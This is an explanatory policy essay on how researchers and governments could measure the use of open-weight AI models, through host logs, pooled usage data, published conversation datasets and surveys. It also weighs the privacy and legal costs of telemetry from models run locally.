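Comparing a large model with a small one would need more care. Suppose hosts handle 80% of requests to a model with 400 billion weights, but only 10% of requests to a model with 8 billion, which can run on a laptop. If hosts report a billion requests for each, the true totals are 1.25 billion for the large model and 10 billion for the small one. The published figures would be equal, even though people use the small model eight times as much.

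## What could researchers learn from shared usage data?

Monthly totals from hosts would show how much people use a model, but little about what they use it for or where its answers go wrong. Researchers who study those questions depend on the data that a single company or university chooses to release. A data-sharing consortium would pool records from several sources under one set of rules.

### What a consortium would have to settle

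Inference hosts could contribute counts of requests and tokens for each model. Application makers, such as the company behind a homework app, know more about who is asking and why. Individual users could donate their own conversations. A university or non-profit could hold all these records, or each contributor could keep its own and run the consortium's queries on them, so that only the results left its servers.

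The members would also have to decide who may run queries and what researchers may publish. A cautious first rule might let academics publish the share of all hosts' combined requests that concern health, but not the text of conversations or figures for a named host.

Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 progress report for the Partnership on AI, found no agreed organisation, process or database for analysing what happens to AI models after release. They reviewed 12 model providers, seven of which offer open models. As of November 2024, none had built tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders. Pratt and Tanjaya point to two examples from other fields: a US government system that samples police reports of road crashes, and a large British database of fraud cases run by Cifas. The crash system is probably the better example for research because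 it needs only a sample of crash reports.

### OpenRouter's 100 trillion tokens

The nearest thing to pooled data comes from OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests on to hundreds of models run by more than 60 providers. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed its records of billions of requests, totalling more than 100 trillion tokens. They concentrated on the year to November 2025. Each record gave the model, provider, time and number of tokens, but not the text. The researchers inferred customers' regions from their billing details, which can assign all of a multinational's use to one country.

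To find out what people were asking for, OpenRouter and the researchers sorted a sample of prompts:

1. OpenRouter picked about 0.25% of prompts at random.
2. Its software passed up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt to a Google service that assigns topics to text.
3. It dropped any topic that the service assigned with a confidence below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. The researchers merged the remaining topics into broad categories such as programming, translation and roleplay.

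By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens. DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion over the year, slightly more than the open-weight models of the next four developers combined. DeepSeek was far less dominant in downloads, with only 9.6% of them in the data of Longpre and colleagues. Roleplay accounted for about 52% of open-weight tokens, and programming for 15 to 20%.

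The records also show whether people stay with a model. Among customers who started using DeepSeek R1 in April 2025, the share still active fell at first, then rose around the third month. The researchers suggest that some had tried other models and come back.

The roleplay figure is easy to misread because it measures tokens rather than people and includes prompts that Google's service labelled as adult content. A chat app normally resends the whole conversation with every new message. If each exchange adds 200 tokens, a chat of 50 exchanges contains 10,000 tokens of text but is counted as 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 255,000. One long story can therefore count for more than hundreds of short questions. Counting tokens also raises programming's share, because requests that involve code often exceed 20,000 tokens.

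It is also unclear whose prompts OpenRouter sorted. Aubakirova and colleagues write that the company sorts prompts only with customers' consent and gives a discount to those who agree to share data. But according to OpenRouter's current data policy, it also samples prompts from customers who have not opted in, and stores the resulting category without linking it to their accounts. If the study included only customers who opted in, the 52% describes people willing to give up some privacy for a discount. If it drew on all customers, the figure is more representative, but many of them had not agreed to take part.

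OpenRouter gives a 1% discount on all use to customers who let it use their prompts and answers to improve its product. OpenRouter's *Input & Output Logging* describes a separate setting that saves the text only for the customer's own review. A hobbyist who spends $50 a month would save 50 cents a month by sharing. A company that spends $1 million a year would save $10,000, but it is more likely to have promised its own customers confidentiality.

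Some developers of closed models make similar offers. OpenAI gives free tokens in return for shared traffic. Google's *Data logging and sharing* asks contributors to leave out anything sensitive or confidential. This protects the people mentioned in the logs, but the logs will underrepresent sensitive uses as a result.

### How much OpenRouter misses

OpenRouter has no data on models that people run on their own machines, as Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge. Models with fewer than 15 billion weights were losing share to larger ones on the platform. But the smaller models are the ones people most often run themselves, so their total use may have grown over the same period. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a Mozilla.ai blog post replying to the study, raises the same objection.

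Much hosted use bypasses OpenRouter too. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, or 30 trillion a day, across open-weight and closed models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Fireworks, a single host, serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day through its customers' customised models alone, according to Lambert's *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026).

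The open-weight share on OpenRouter has roughly doubled since the study. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts it at 69.1% of the tokens attributed to named models in one week of mid-2026. These figures cover one platform, not all AI use. Mozilla announced in 2026 that open models power roughly a third of "real-world AI usage", but according to Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, its analysis draws on OpenRouter's 100-trillion-token dataset, so the third probably describes only OpenRouter in late 2025.

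### Conversations that outsiders can read

Several research teams have published the text of conversations, which lets other researchers ask questions that nobody thought of at the time. For example, they can count how often users repeat a request after a bad answer, or re-sort the conversations into better categories.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of one million conversations with 25 models. They collected it between April and August 2023 from about 210,000 internet addresses, through a free website where visitors could chat with models and compare them. Many conversations were with Vicuna, an open-weight model based on Meta's LLaMA. The team ran Vicuna on its own servers, so the dataset covers open-weight models but not their use on people's own computers. The team warns that the visitors were mainly hobbyists and researchers, who may ask trick questions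 that ordinary users would not. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of the conversations, and the team left these in for others to study.

WildChat, from Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), contains one million conversations with about 200,000 users. The team gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats published. Both models are closed, so WildChat includes no use of open-weight models. Users didn't need an account, and the team suspected that this attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid if they could be identified.

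In 2024, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend introduced ShareLM, a browser add-on that lets people donate their conversations from most chat sites. Each conversation first stays in the user's browser, where the user can delete it before the add-on uploads it. The team publishes the donations together with older datasets. The combined collection had more than 2.3 million conversations with over 40 models, and most of the conversations came from the older datasets.

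Among these sources, only ShareLM could capture local use, and only some of it. Someone who uses a model on their own computer through a web page could in principle donate the chat, if the add-on supports that page. The add-on can't collect anything from a desktop app or a command line. Donors also choose which conversations to share, so a person might share nine chats about recipes and delete one about a diagnosis.

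### What researchers found in WildChat

Before releasing WildChat, its creators used software to remove personal details such as names and phone numbers, and replaced internet addresses with codes, but the software missed a lot. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found personal information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. People who want a letter translated often paste in the whole thing, including the address at the top. The paper also found detailed accounts of sexual preferences and drug use, which a search for names and phone numbers won't catch.

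Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Breaking News* that outsiders could trace some conversations to where they came from. They searched WildChat for requests that seemed to come from journalists and matched the model's answers to articles on the web, which led them to two news agencies. Some of the journalists had pasted confidential correspondence with sources into the chatbot. The journalists had agreed to let others publish their chats, but their sources had not.

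In October 2024 WildChat's creators deleted the conversations that these researchers had flagged. Anyone who had already downloaded the dataset still had them.

### Who may see the records

Publishing data openly costs little and lets anyone check a result. OpenRouter offers daily totals for its 50 most used models, and its *LLM Rankings* lets anyone republish the rankings with attribution. Totals for widely used models reveal little about individuals, so publishing them seems clearly right. Publishing conversations is much riskier, because nobody can take them back. WildChat's creators eventually settled on an open version that leaves out toxic conversations and a full version that researchers must apply for.

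A consortium could instead vet researchers before they see any data. The most developed procedure is in Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants to study a systemic risk applies to a national regulator. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses who funds the work, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. It then asks the platform to give access. The platform can ask for changes within 15 days on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

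The main attraction of the vetting procedure in Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is that the company holding the data doesn't choose who studies it. OpenRouter currently makes that choice for its own data. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) uses 90 days of token logs from the company, which invites other researchers to get in touch, but a researcher whose work might embarrass OpenRouter has no right to the same logs. Article 40 wouldn't help, because a host that answers its customers privately is generally not an online platform under the Act. A consortium would have to write similar rules into its members' contracts. Vetting is also slow, and other scientists can't check a result unless they are vetted too.

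The third option is a query system, in which researchers send a question and receive only a total, such as the number of programming requests to each model in March. Nobody outside the contributing companies sees any text. But researchers can't discover a problem by reading examples, so they learn only about categories that somebody has already defined. If "education" is a single category, they can't tell pupils who want an explanation from those who want a finished essay.

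Totals can also reveal business secrets. Suppose three hosts handle 70, 20 and 10 million requests to a model, and the consortium publishes the total of 100 million. The second host can subtract its own 20 million and conclude that the largest handles at most 80 million, within 15% of the actual figure. If only two hosts offered the model, each could calculate the other's exact figure. Statistical offices avoid this by withholding totals that one or two firms dominate. A consortium could do the same, or add noise as the privacy systems for telemetry do, but figures for models that few hosts offer would then be missing or unreliable.

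A consortium could offer different levels of access. It could publish monthly totals, answer most other questions through queries, and let vetted researchers read a small sample of conversations that users had agreed to share.

### What pooling would add

Existing sources disagree about the share of tokens that open-weight models handle, and outsiders can't tell why. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August 2026 on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter. That is 13 points below the share Tunguz gives for OpenRouter. The two services may attract different customers, or they may count tokens or classify models differently. A consortium that applied the same definitions to both could find out why their shares differ.

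Hosts that use the same category names can still report figures that aren't comparable, because their classifiers may differ in accuracy. Suppose programming makes up 40% of requests at each of two hosts, but one host's classifier recognises 95% of those requests and the other's recognises 70%. If neither classifier mislabels other requests as programming, the hosts would report 38% and 28%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that their customers differ. The consortium could measure this error without any real user's text by running both classifiers on the same invented conversations, whose topics it already knows.

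Trends are even easier to misread. Suppose host A handles 30 million requests, 70% of them to open-weight models, and host B handles 70 million, 20% of them to open-weight models. Their combined open-weight share is 35%. A year later, A has grown to 70 million requests and B has shrunk to 30 million. The open-weight share has fallen to 65% at A and 15% at B, yet the combined share has risen 15 points to 50%, because customers have moved to the host where open-weight models are more popular. Readers of a single published total would miss this, but a consortium with each host's figures would see it.

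Shared usage data should include the number of requests as well as the number of tokens. On OpenRouter, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 in less than two years, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. At that rate, a host's token count could roughly quadruple without any increase in requests.

Pooling would help less with measuring harm, because a customer banned for fraud by one host can open an account at another, and the consortium would count two suspicious customers. The hosts would have to share customers' identities to recognise them as one person, as companies do when they check applicants against a fraud database. That could be worth doing for other reasons, but it would turn a research project into an enforcement tool and give law-abiding customers a reason to object.

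### Why contributors might refuse

Pratt and Tanjaya describe several obstacles to sharing usage data besides the personal data in logs. A host may have promised its business customers not to reveal how they use or customise a model, or it may have no contract that lets it pass information to the model's developer. Companies also worry that competitors will study their figures, or that openness will expose them to legal scrutiny. Because there are no common templates or agreed responsibilities, each organisation can argue that the work belongs to somebody else, which Pratt and Tanjaya call "finger-pointing".

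The missing templates seem the easiest of these problems to fix, since a small group of hosts could agree on a form within months. Publishing only totals would remove most of the personal data, but companies would still worry about competitors. Delaying publication by six months would make the figures much less useful to competitors and only slightly less useful to historians or economists, though regulators watching for sudden changes would lose more. Promises to business customers will take longest to resolve, because companies would have to change their contracts one by one. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest bringing up data sharing when companies negotiate those contracts. Application makers can also be reluctant to share data. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an economic study based on OpenRouter data, notes that some apps don't let OpenRouter display their usage.

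Companies tend to publish usage figures that make them look good. Fireworks announced its 40 trillion daily tokens at its own conference, and Lambert counts start-ups' marketing figures among the main evidence on how widely people use open models. A voluntary consortium would have the same problem, because a host with falling traffic could leave or never join. Suppose ten hosts each handle 10 million requests a month. Over a year, eight grow to 11 million, while the other two drop to 3 million and leave. The remaining members would report 10% growth, although the total for all ten had fallen from 100 million to 94 million. To reduce this bias, members could commit in advance to several years of reporting, or a law could make reporting compulsory.

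People who run models at home would be the hardest contributors to recruit, since many chose local software for its privacy. OpenRouter can offer its customers a discount for sharing their usage data, but the maker of a free runtime can't, because its users already pay nothing.

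## What can surveys of users find out that logs cannot?

One member of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, described using language models in therapy and keeping them on local hardware to protect patients' privacy. No host has a record of this use, and telemetry would show little more than the hardware and perhaps the model. An interviewer could ask why the user chose an open-weight model, what they changed in it and how well it has worked.

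Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, found this example in discussions posted between March 2023 and January 2025. Members gave several reasons for running models locally. Some had seen an online service change without notice and break their work. One had calculated that processing 8 billion tokens cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest online service. Others wanted "uncensored" models, fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests, for horror stories or erotic roleplay.

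The study can't show how common each reason is, because it used the threads with the most comments, and people who post about local models are probably more enthusiastic than most people who run them. A survey could list these reasons as possible answers and count how many people choose each. Finding respondents is harder, since nobody keeps a list of people who run models at home. One student posted a two-minute questionnaire on Hugging Face's forum, titled *Survey on Local vs Self-hosted LLMs and Privacy (Academic Research)*. A post like that reaches people who enjoy discussing local models but misses users who never visit forums, such as an accountant who installed LM Studio on a colleague's advice.

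Users' answers about results need more caution than their answers about reasons. A user may report that a model's code worked because they never noticed a mistake in it, and they can only guess how long the job would have taken without the model.

### What existing surveys count as use

Several organisations have asked developers or businesses about open models, and the shares they report range from under 3% to 79%. The highest comes from *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, which describes a global survey of developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData, a market research company, ran the survey with Mozilla in May 2026. Amplify Partners, which invests in technology start-ups, published *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), and the largest group of its respondents called themselves founders or AI engineers. INE, Spain's national statistics institute, draws its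 sample from a register of firms, so firms can't volunteer.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlashData | 1,494 developers adding AI to applications | any use of an open model | 79% |
| SlashData | the same developers | running an open model in production | about 40% |
| Amplify Partners | more than 1,000 engineers building with AI | any use of an open-weight model | 45% |
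| INE | Spanish firms with at least 10 employees | open-source AI that the firm's own staff modified | about 2.7% |

Much of the gap comes from the definitions. SlashData's 79% includes developers who are only experimenting. Of that 79%, about half run an open model in production (in a live product or service), which is 40% of the whole sample. The same calculation gives 45% for closed models, so open models trail in production even though they lead when any use counts.

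INE's figure is low partly because only 12.4% of the firms use AI. Of those, 21.7% have open-source AI that their own staff modified. A firm that runs an open-weight model unchanged has no obvious answer to choose, because the other options are AI written in-house, modified commercial AI, ready-made commercial AI and work by outside contractors. The figure also includes other kinds of open-source AI, such as software that recognises objects in photographs.

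Survey results also depend on who is asked. SlashData and Amplify Partners both questioned people who build AI products, yet their figures for any use of open models differ by 34 points. Geography probably explains only part of this. SlashData found 89% adoption in both Greater China and East Asia, but even if a third of its respondents lived in those regions, the share elsewhere would still be 74%. The gap is proportionally larger for people who use only open models, who make up 29% of SlashData's respondents and fewer than 5% of Amplify's.

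Some respondents may also be unsure which models are open, since even people who run surveys can get this wrong. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, which reports a survey of more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries, lists Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max among open-source technologies. Alibaba launched that model only as an online service, without releasing its weights.

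A Linux Foundation study found that 41% of organisations' AI infrastructure is open source, according to Tech Newsday's *Open Source AI Adoption Surges With Cost Savings*. This is a share of infrastructure, so it can't be compared with a share of developers or firms. The study also found that 94% of organisations had adopted some form of AI, nearly eight times INE's figure for Spain. Differences in country and date may explain some of the gap, but its size suggests that the study mostly reached organisations already interested in AI.

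More respondents wouldn't solve these problems. More than 30,000 people took part in this year's survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, according to its summary, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). But respondents chose to take part, and the company recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out. In Stack Overflow's summary, Anthropic and OpenAI are almost level as the most used model providers, and Google is a distant third. A ranking by company can't show how much people use open-weight models, since Google makes both the closed Gemini and the open-weight Gemma.

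None of these figures separates developers who run a model on their own machines from those who use it through an inference host, so the existing surveys leave local use almost entirely unmeasured.

### Asking about misuse

People will admit to some hidden uses of AI. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) surveyed 180 users of language models, and 112 (62%) said they had concealed their use from somebody. Admitting this in an anonymous survey carries little risk, but someone who has used a model for fraud has much more to lose and may not trust a promise of anonymity.

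A list experiment lets people reveal a sensitive activity without admitting to it individually. Researchers split respondents into two groups at random. The first group sees a list of harmless activities:

- changed a password
- played a video game
- bought a train ticket online
- asked an AI model for a recipe

The second group sees the same list plus "used an AI model to trick someone out of money". Everyone reports only how many of the activities they have done in the past year, not which ones. If the first group's average is 2.10 and the second's is 2.14, the difference of 0.04 suggests that 4% of respondents have committed this kind of fraud.

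*Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies the method to AI models instead of people, sets out two assumptions. Adding the sensitive item must not change how people answer about the others, and people must count truthfully. People who have done all five things may not count truthfully, because answering "5" reveals that they have done the sensitive one. Researchers therefore choose the harmless items so that few people will have done all of them.

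The price of this protection is a large chance error, since the harmless activities vary from person to person and hide the small difference that matters. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation σ, and each group has *n* people, the standard error of the estimated share is

σ × √(2/*n*)

With 2,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of one item, the standard error is √(2/2,000), or about 3.2 percentage points. If the true share were 1%, 95 out of 100 experiments would give an estimate between −5% and 7%. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 80,000 people in each group, and even then a share of 1% would be only two standard errors from zero. Asking the same 4,000 people directly would give a standard error of 0.16 points, but people with something to hide could lie. Randomised response has the same weakness.

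A double list makes better use of each respondent. Everybody answers two lists, and which one includes the sensitive item is random. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used this design in July 2026 with 1,996 people who take paid studies on the website Prolific. The sensitive item was having ever used an AI tool to help complete such a study. The researchers also asked another 504 people the question directly, to compare the two methods. If the counts on each list had a standard deviation of one item and a person's two counts were unrelated, 1,996 people would give a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, the same as a single list with about 4,000 people. That is precise enough to detect something a fifth of people do, but not something one in a hundred does.

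Careless answers cause an error that a larger sample won't reduce. Someone who picks a number at random from 0 to 4 gives 2 on average, while someone who picks from 0 to 5 gives 2.5. If 2% of respondents answer this way, that difference of 0.5 adds one percentage point to the estimate. A researcher could then estimate that 1% of people commit fraud when nobody does.

List experiments would therefore work best for common but embarrassing habits, such as using models for sexual roleplay. A researcher with access to several thousand local users could estimate how many of them do this, but could not use the method to measure serious crime, which is too rare.

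### Asking victims and frontline staff

Victims have less reason than offenders to hide what happened. The Office for National Statistics' Crime Survey for England and Wales is an example of how to question them. Interviewers ask a random sample of residents which crimes they have experienced in the past year, including those they never reported. The survey has covered fraud since 2015 and finds far more of it than victims report to the authorities.

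Interviewers could ask whether AI was involved, but many victims wouldn't know. Even someone who learns that the relative on a video call was fake can rarely tell which model produced the face. The survey could still show whether fraud as a whole was rising. If the share of adults who are victims rose from 6% to 7% in the year after a developer released a powerful model, it might be because criminals used that model, switched to a closed one, or found a weakness in a new payment app.

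People who deal with harm at work, such as teachers, doctors and bank fraud investigators, see more cases than a typical victim does. A few hundred of them could describe new kinds of abuse long before a population survey found enough victims to identify them. Counting cases is harder because several respondents may report the same one. If a pupil makes a fake nude image of a classmate, all 60 teachers at the school may hear about it and report it in a survey. Researchers can reduce this problem by questioning one person per school or asking only about cases the respondent handled personally.

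These professionals usually see only what a model produced, so they can't identify the model either. Police specialists who examine seized computers are an exception, because they may find the model's files on the offender's drive. If they recorded the model and runtime on a short form, their records would be some of the best evidence available on which open-weight models criminals use. The records would cover only offenders who had been caught and had kept the files.

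### A regular survey of local use

A government could fill much of the gap by adding a few questions to a survey that it already runs. Statistics offices in the EU already ask about AI. In 2025 a third of people surveyed had used generative AI tools in the previous three months, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). Five further questions would cover the basics of local use:

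1. In the past three months, have you used an AI model that runs on your own computer or phone and works with the internet switched off?
2. Which program and which model did you use?
3. What did you mostly use it for?
4. Why did you choose it over an online service?
5. Had you or anyone else modified the model, and if so, how?

The respondents should be a probability sample, meaning people chosen at random from the population with known chances of selection. If 2% of 10,000 adults surveyed run models locally, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about 0.3 percentage points, so a rise to 3% the next year would be easy to detect. The 200 local users in the sample would also give a rough picture of local users in general. If 30% of them had a modified model, the margin on that figure would be about six percentage points. In practice, complex sampling would widen these margins somewhat.

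The second question is meant to catch mistakes. If only 1% of the other 9,800 people wrongly said they ran a model locally, perhaps because they had installed a chatbot's app, they would add 98 false answers to the 200 true ones. Asking people to name the program would expose most of these errors. It would also identify people whose phones came with a closed model built in, such as Google's Gemini Nano, which can run offline but is not open-weight.

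Firms need their own version, because an employee answering at home may not know where the company's chatbot runs. National statistics offices already send firms a yearly questionnaire based on a common European template, according to Eurostat (2025). They could add a question about whether the firm runs AI models it has downloaded, on its own machines or rented ones. This would include firms that use an open-weight model unchanged, which INE's current options don't clearly cover.

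Survey questions should keep the same wording from year to year. Until 2025, Stack Overflow asked developers whether they used AI tools in their "development process". In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents in their "role at work", and it stopped asking who was a developer by profession. Our World in Data had to define professional developers differently for 2026, so a change in its figures may not reflect a change in behaviour. If a question has to change, statisticians can ask half the sample the old version and the other half the new version for one year, and measure the difference.

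Some people will refuse to take part, and those who run models at home for privacy may refuse more often. If local users were 2% of the people invited, and 30% of them responded compared with 50% of everyone else, they would make up only 1.2% of respondents. Placing the questions in a general survey about technology should reduce this error, because people would decide whether to take part before learning that it covers local models.

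## Would monitoring defeat the privacy that local use provides?

When someone runs a model on a disconnected computer, no company receives the conversation, so they don't have to trust a privacy policy to keep it from being lost, sold or handed over. A reporting channel would change this even if it carried very little data. Users would have to trust the software's makers to send only what they describe, and trust the collector to guard the data and not ask for more later. The people with the most to lose often wouldn't be the ones deciding whether to turn reporting on, as when a therapist uses the model to discuss a patient's secrets. Mistakes also couldn't be undone once a stranger had a copy of the data.

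### Who runs models locally for privacy

Some of the clearest examples of local use for privacy come from researchers who handle confidential material. *Can AI interview?* (2026) describes a system that conducts research interviews by chat. Its developers built it to work with open-weight models on servers they control, so that participants' personal stories stay there. Sending the interviews to a commercial provider would also require a formal agreement under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with assurances that are hard to get from large companies. *MITRA* (2026) presents an assistant that searches a physics collaboration's internal documents. It runs a small quantised model through Ollama on the collaboration's own machines, which keeps unpublished results inside the collaboration's network. The developers also mention lower costs but call privacy the more critical benefit.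 In medicine, *lm-Meter* (2025) argues that models running on the user's device fit the US health-privacy law, HIPAA, because they don't send patients' data across public networks.

Hobbyists have similar reasons. Lee and colleagues found that members of r/LocalLLaMA often mentioned privacy and control, and one objected to sending data to "some American company that's getting rich off my data". This evidence doesn't show what share of local users care mainly about privacy, but it does show that some patients, interviewees and scientists depend on local use.

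Local use is also less private than some of these people may assume. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) recovered prompts from a computer's memory after the model had answered, and found that consumer apps can save prompts to disk as readable text. A flaw in llama.cpp let one authorised user of a shared server restore another user's saved conversation in all 200 attempts. Some people also leave their Ollama servers open to the internet. Text can therefore leak even without a reporting channel. But most of these weaknesses expose one machine or server at a time, while a collector would hold data about everyone who reports, which would make it a more attractive target.

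### What a report reveals without any text

Even counting installations, the least detailed form of monitoring, carries some risk, because every message over the internet arrives with a network address. Universities, newspapers and law firms often have addresses registered in their own names. A home user's address identifies the internet provider, which knows who the subscriber is. From this level of monitoring, an observer learns only that someone at the address runs a certain program, which is rarely a secret. The next level, which identifies the exact model, can reveal more if the model is a fine-tune for sexual roleplay or trauma counselling.

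Hardware can identify a machine even if the collector discards its address. Suppose a runtime has a million users and each report includes the country, graphics card, memory size and software version. One user shares a country with 1 in 30 of the others, a card with 1 in 50, a memory size with 1 in 20 and a version with 1 in 10. If these are unrelated, the number of users who match on all four is about

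1,000,000 / (30 × 50 × 20 × 10) ≈ 3

Adding a model that 1 in 100 people use would usually narrow the matches to one. In practice the fields are related, because computers with expensive graphics cards tend to have a lot of memory. Ordinary machines would therefore be harder to single out than this estimate suggests, and unusual ones easier. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, tested this kind of identification on web browsers in 2010. Of about 470,000 browsers that visited its test page, 83.6% had a unique combination of fonts, plug-ins and other settings.

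Reports at the third rung, the amount of use, also reveal timing. Rao and colleagues relay a warning that timestamps and activity details could help an outsider identify a user even if the attached ID reveals nothing. vLLM's ten-minute messages, for example, show when a server starts and stops. Someone who knew which reports came from a particular law firm might guess, without seeing any text, that a merger was coming if the firm's machines ran all night for a week.

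### Thieves, courts and new purposes

A breach exposes whatever the collector has kept, so the harm grows as the data collected becomes more revealing. In November 2025 an intruder copied data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on its website for developers. The data included customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts, because Mixpanel didn't have any. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found an unprotected DeepSeek database with more than a million log entries, some of which contained users' chats.

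Courts can demand data that a company has promised to delete. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright suit. The order covered new conversations until September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute.

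A collector could also make it easier for police to investigate people who run models at home. American police generally need a judge's warrant to search a home computer, but they can often get a company's connection records with a subpoena, which doesn't require a judge's approval. A report that someone at a particular address ran a particular model at a given time might then help them get the warrant. Investigators could use these records in fraud cases, which many people would welcome, but they could also use them to find a journalist's source.

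Data collection also tends to grow. vLLM and TRL report more fields than they used to, and GPT4All's developers expanded the data they collected from volunteers. Those changes served engineering or training, but other companies have found new uses for data after collecting it. Avast's antivirus software recorded which websites its users visited. An Avast subsidiary sold the records to more than 100 other companies, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which made Avast pay $16.5 million in 2024. Starting with limited collection gives little protection against such growth, because an ordinary software update can add a field.

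### Questions people stop asking

People may change what they ask if they think someone is watching. In June 2013 newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The legal scholar Jon Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects then fell by about a fifth, although reading them was legal.

The closest evidence for language models is a survey by Zufferey and colleagues, which *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes. The analysis covers 277 chatbot users who said how often they shared ten kinds of personal data, including political views and criminal records. Those who ran a model locally reported sharing most kinds more often, which is consistent with feeling more in control. But people with sensitive matters to discuss may also be more likely to set up a local model, so the survey can't show that privacy made them more open.

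This harm depends on what users believe as well as what the software sends. Someone who hears that a runtime has "telemetry" may not check whether it reports prompts or only a version number. An ethics board might also reject any program with a reporting channel if researchers have promised participants that nothing will leave the researchers' server.

### What the law requires

In the EU, even anonymous telemetry can require consent. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, quoted in Hunton's *EDPB publishes guidelines to clarify scope of EU cookie notice and consent*, requires users to be given clear information and to consent before anyone stores information on their device or reads information already there. The exceptions are for transmitting a message and for providing a service the user has explicitly requested. This rule, often called the cookie law, protects the device itself. In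 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the lottery company Planet49, that it applies whether or not the information is personal. The court also ruled that a pre-ticked box isn't consent, so opt-out telemetry can't count a user's silence as agreement.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, interprets the rule broadly. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, the board's 2023 guidelines cover active access to network addresses, device fingerprints and programming interfaces. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* warns that this reading may have unintended consequences, and the guidelines don't bind courts. Still, a runtime that reads a Paris laptop's memory size and reports it probably needs the owner's consent. Adding noise or splitting the number between two servers wouldn't change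 this, because the rule applies when the software reads the device. It is less clear how the rule applies to a rented server in a data centre.

The GDPR also applies if the data relates to an identifiable person. IP addresses usually count as such data if the collector can lawfully learn who the subscriber is, and collecting prompts about health or politics generally requires explicit consent. Inference hosts face fewer legal obstacles because they count requests on their own machines, where Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive has little bearing. A law requiring them to report would also give them the legal basis they need under the GDPR.

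The EU is now revising both laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the rules on reading individuals' personal data from their devices out of Article 5(3) and into the GDPR. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objected in *ePrivacy position omnibus* (2026) that this would weaken a rule designed to prevent intrusion at the device. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a version that keeps the rules in Article 5(3). Rijo (2026) explains in *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent* that this version would exempt six purposes from consent. Reading data for any other purpose would need consent or a specific basis in EU or national law, so legislators could still make telemetry compulsory.

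One of the six exceptions, for usage statistics, would let a provider measure its own audience with anonymous, aggregated data, but it fits local AI badly. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the provider could not pass the data to third parties, combine it with other data or use it for another purpose. The maker of a runtime could perhaps count its own users this way, but sending the figures to a model's developer or a regulator, as most monitoring proposals require, would probably need consent. An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026*, also limited the exception to an "online service", which would exclude a program running offline. Another exception, for security, might allow a runtime to check for updates. However, LM Studio's maker also uses those checks to learn about its users' hardware, and the Council's text rules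 out a second purpose.

The Council's text would make some kinds of sharing easier. If a collector replaced identifying details with codes, the reports would no longer count as personal data for researchers who couldn't work out who sent them. But if a user refused consent, the software could not request it again for the same purpose for four months. None of this is law yet. KIberblick reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The Council's text would give member states 24 months from the law's entry into force to apply the device rules, so the current rules are unlikely to change before 2029.

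The United States has no general federal law requiring consent for telemetry. The FTC can act against companies that mislead people about it, as it did with Avast, and HIPAA restricts what hospitals and doctors may share. California and some other states let residents find out what data larger businesses hold about them and have it deleted. An American company can therefore usually turn telemetry on by default, as long as it is honest about what it collects.

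### What careful design can remove

The most effective protection is to collect only totals. If the user's own computer adds up a week's use and sends one number, perhaps with random noise added or through secure aggregation, the collector has no conversations for a thief to steal or a court to demand. But totals can still reveal a small group. In 2017 the fitness app Strava published a map of its users' combined exercise routes, without names. Two months later people noticed that it outlined military bases in countries such as Syria, where few other people used the app. A count of models by town could similarly expose a lone laboratory, so the collector would have to withhold counts for small groups.

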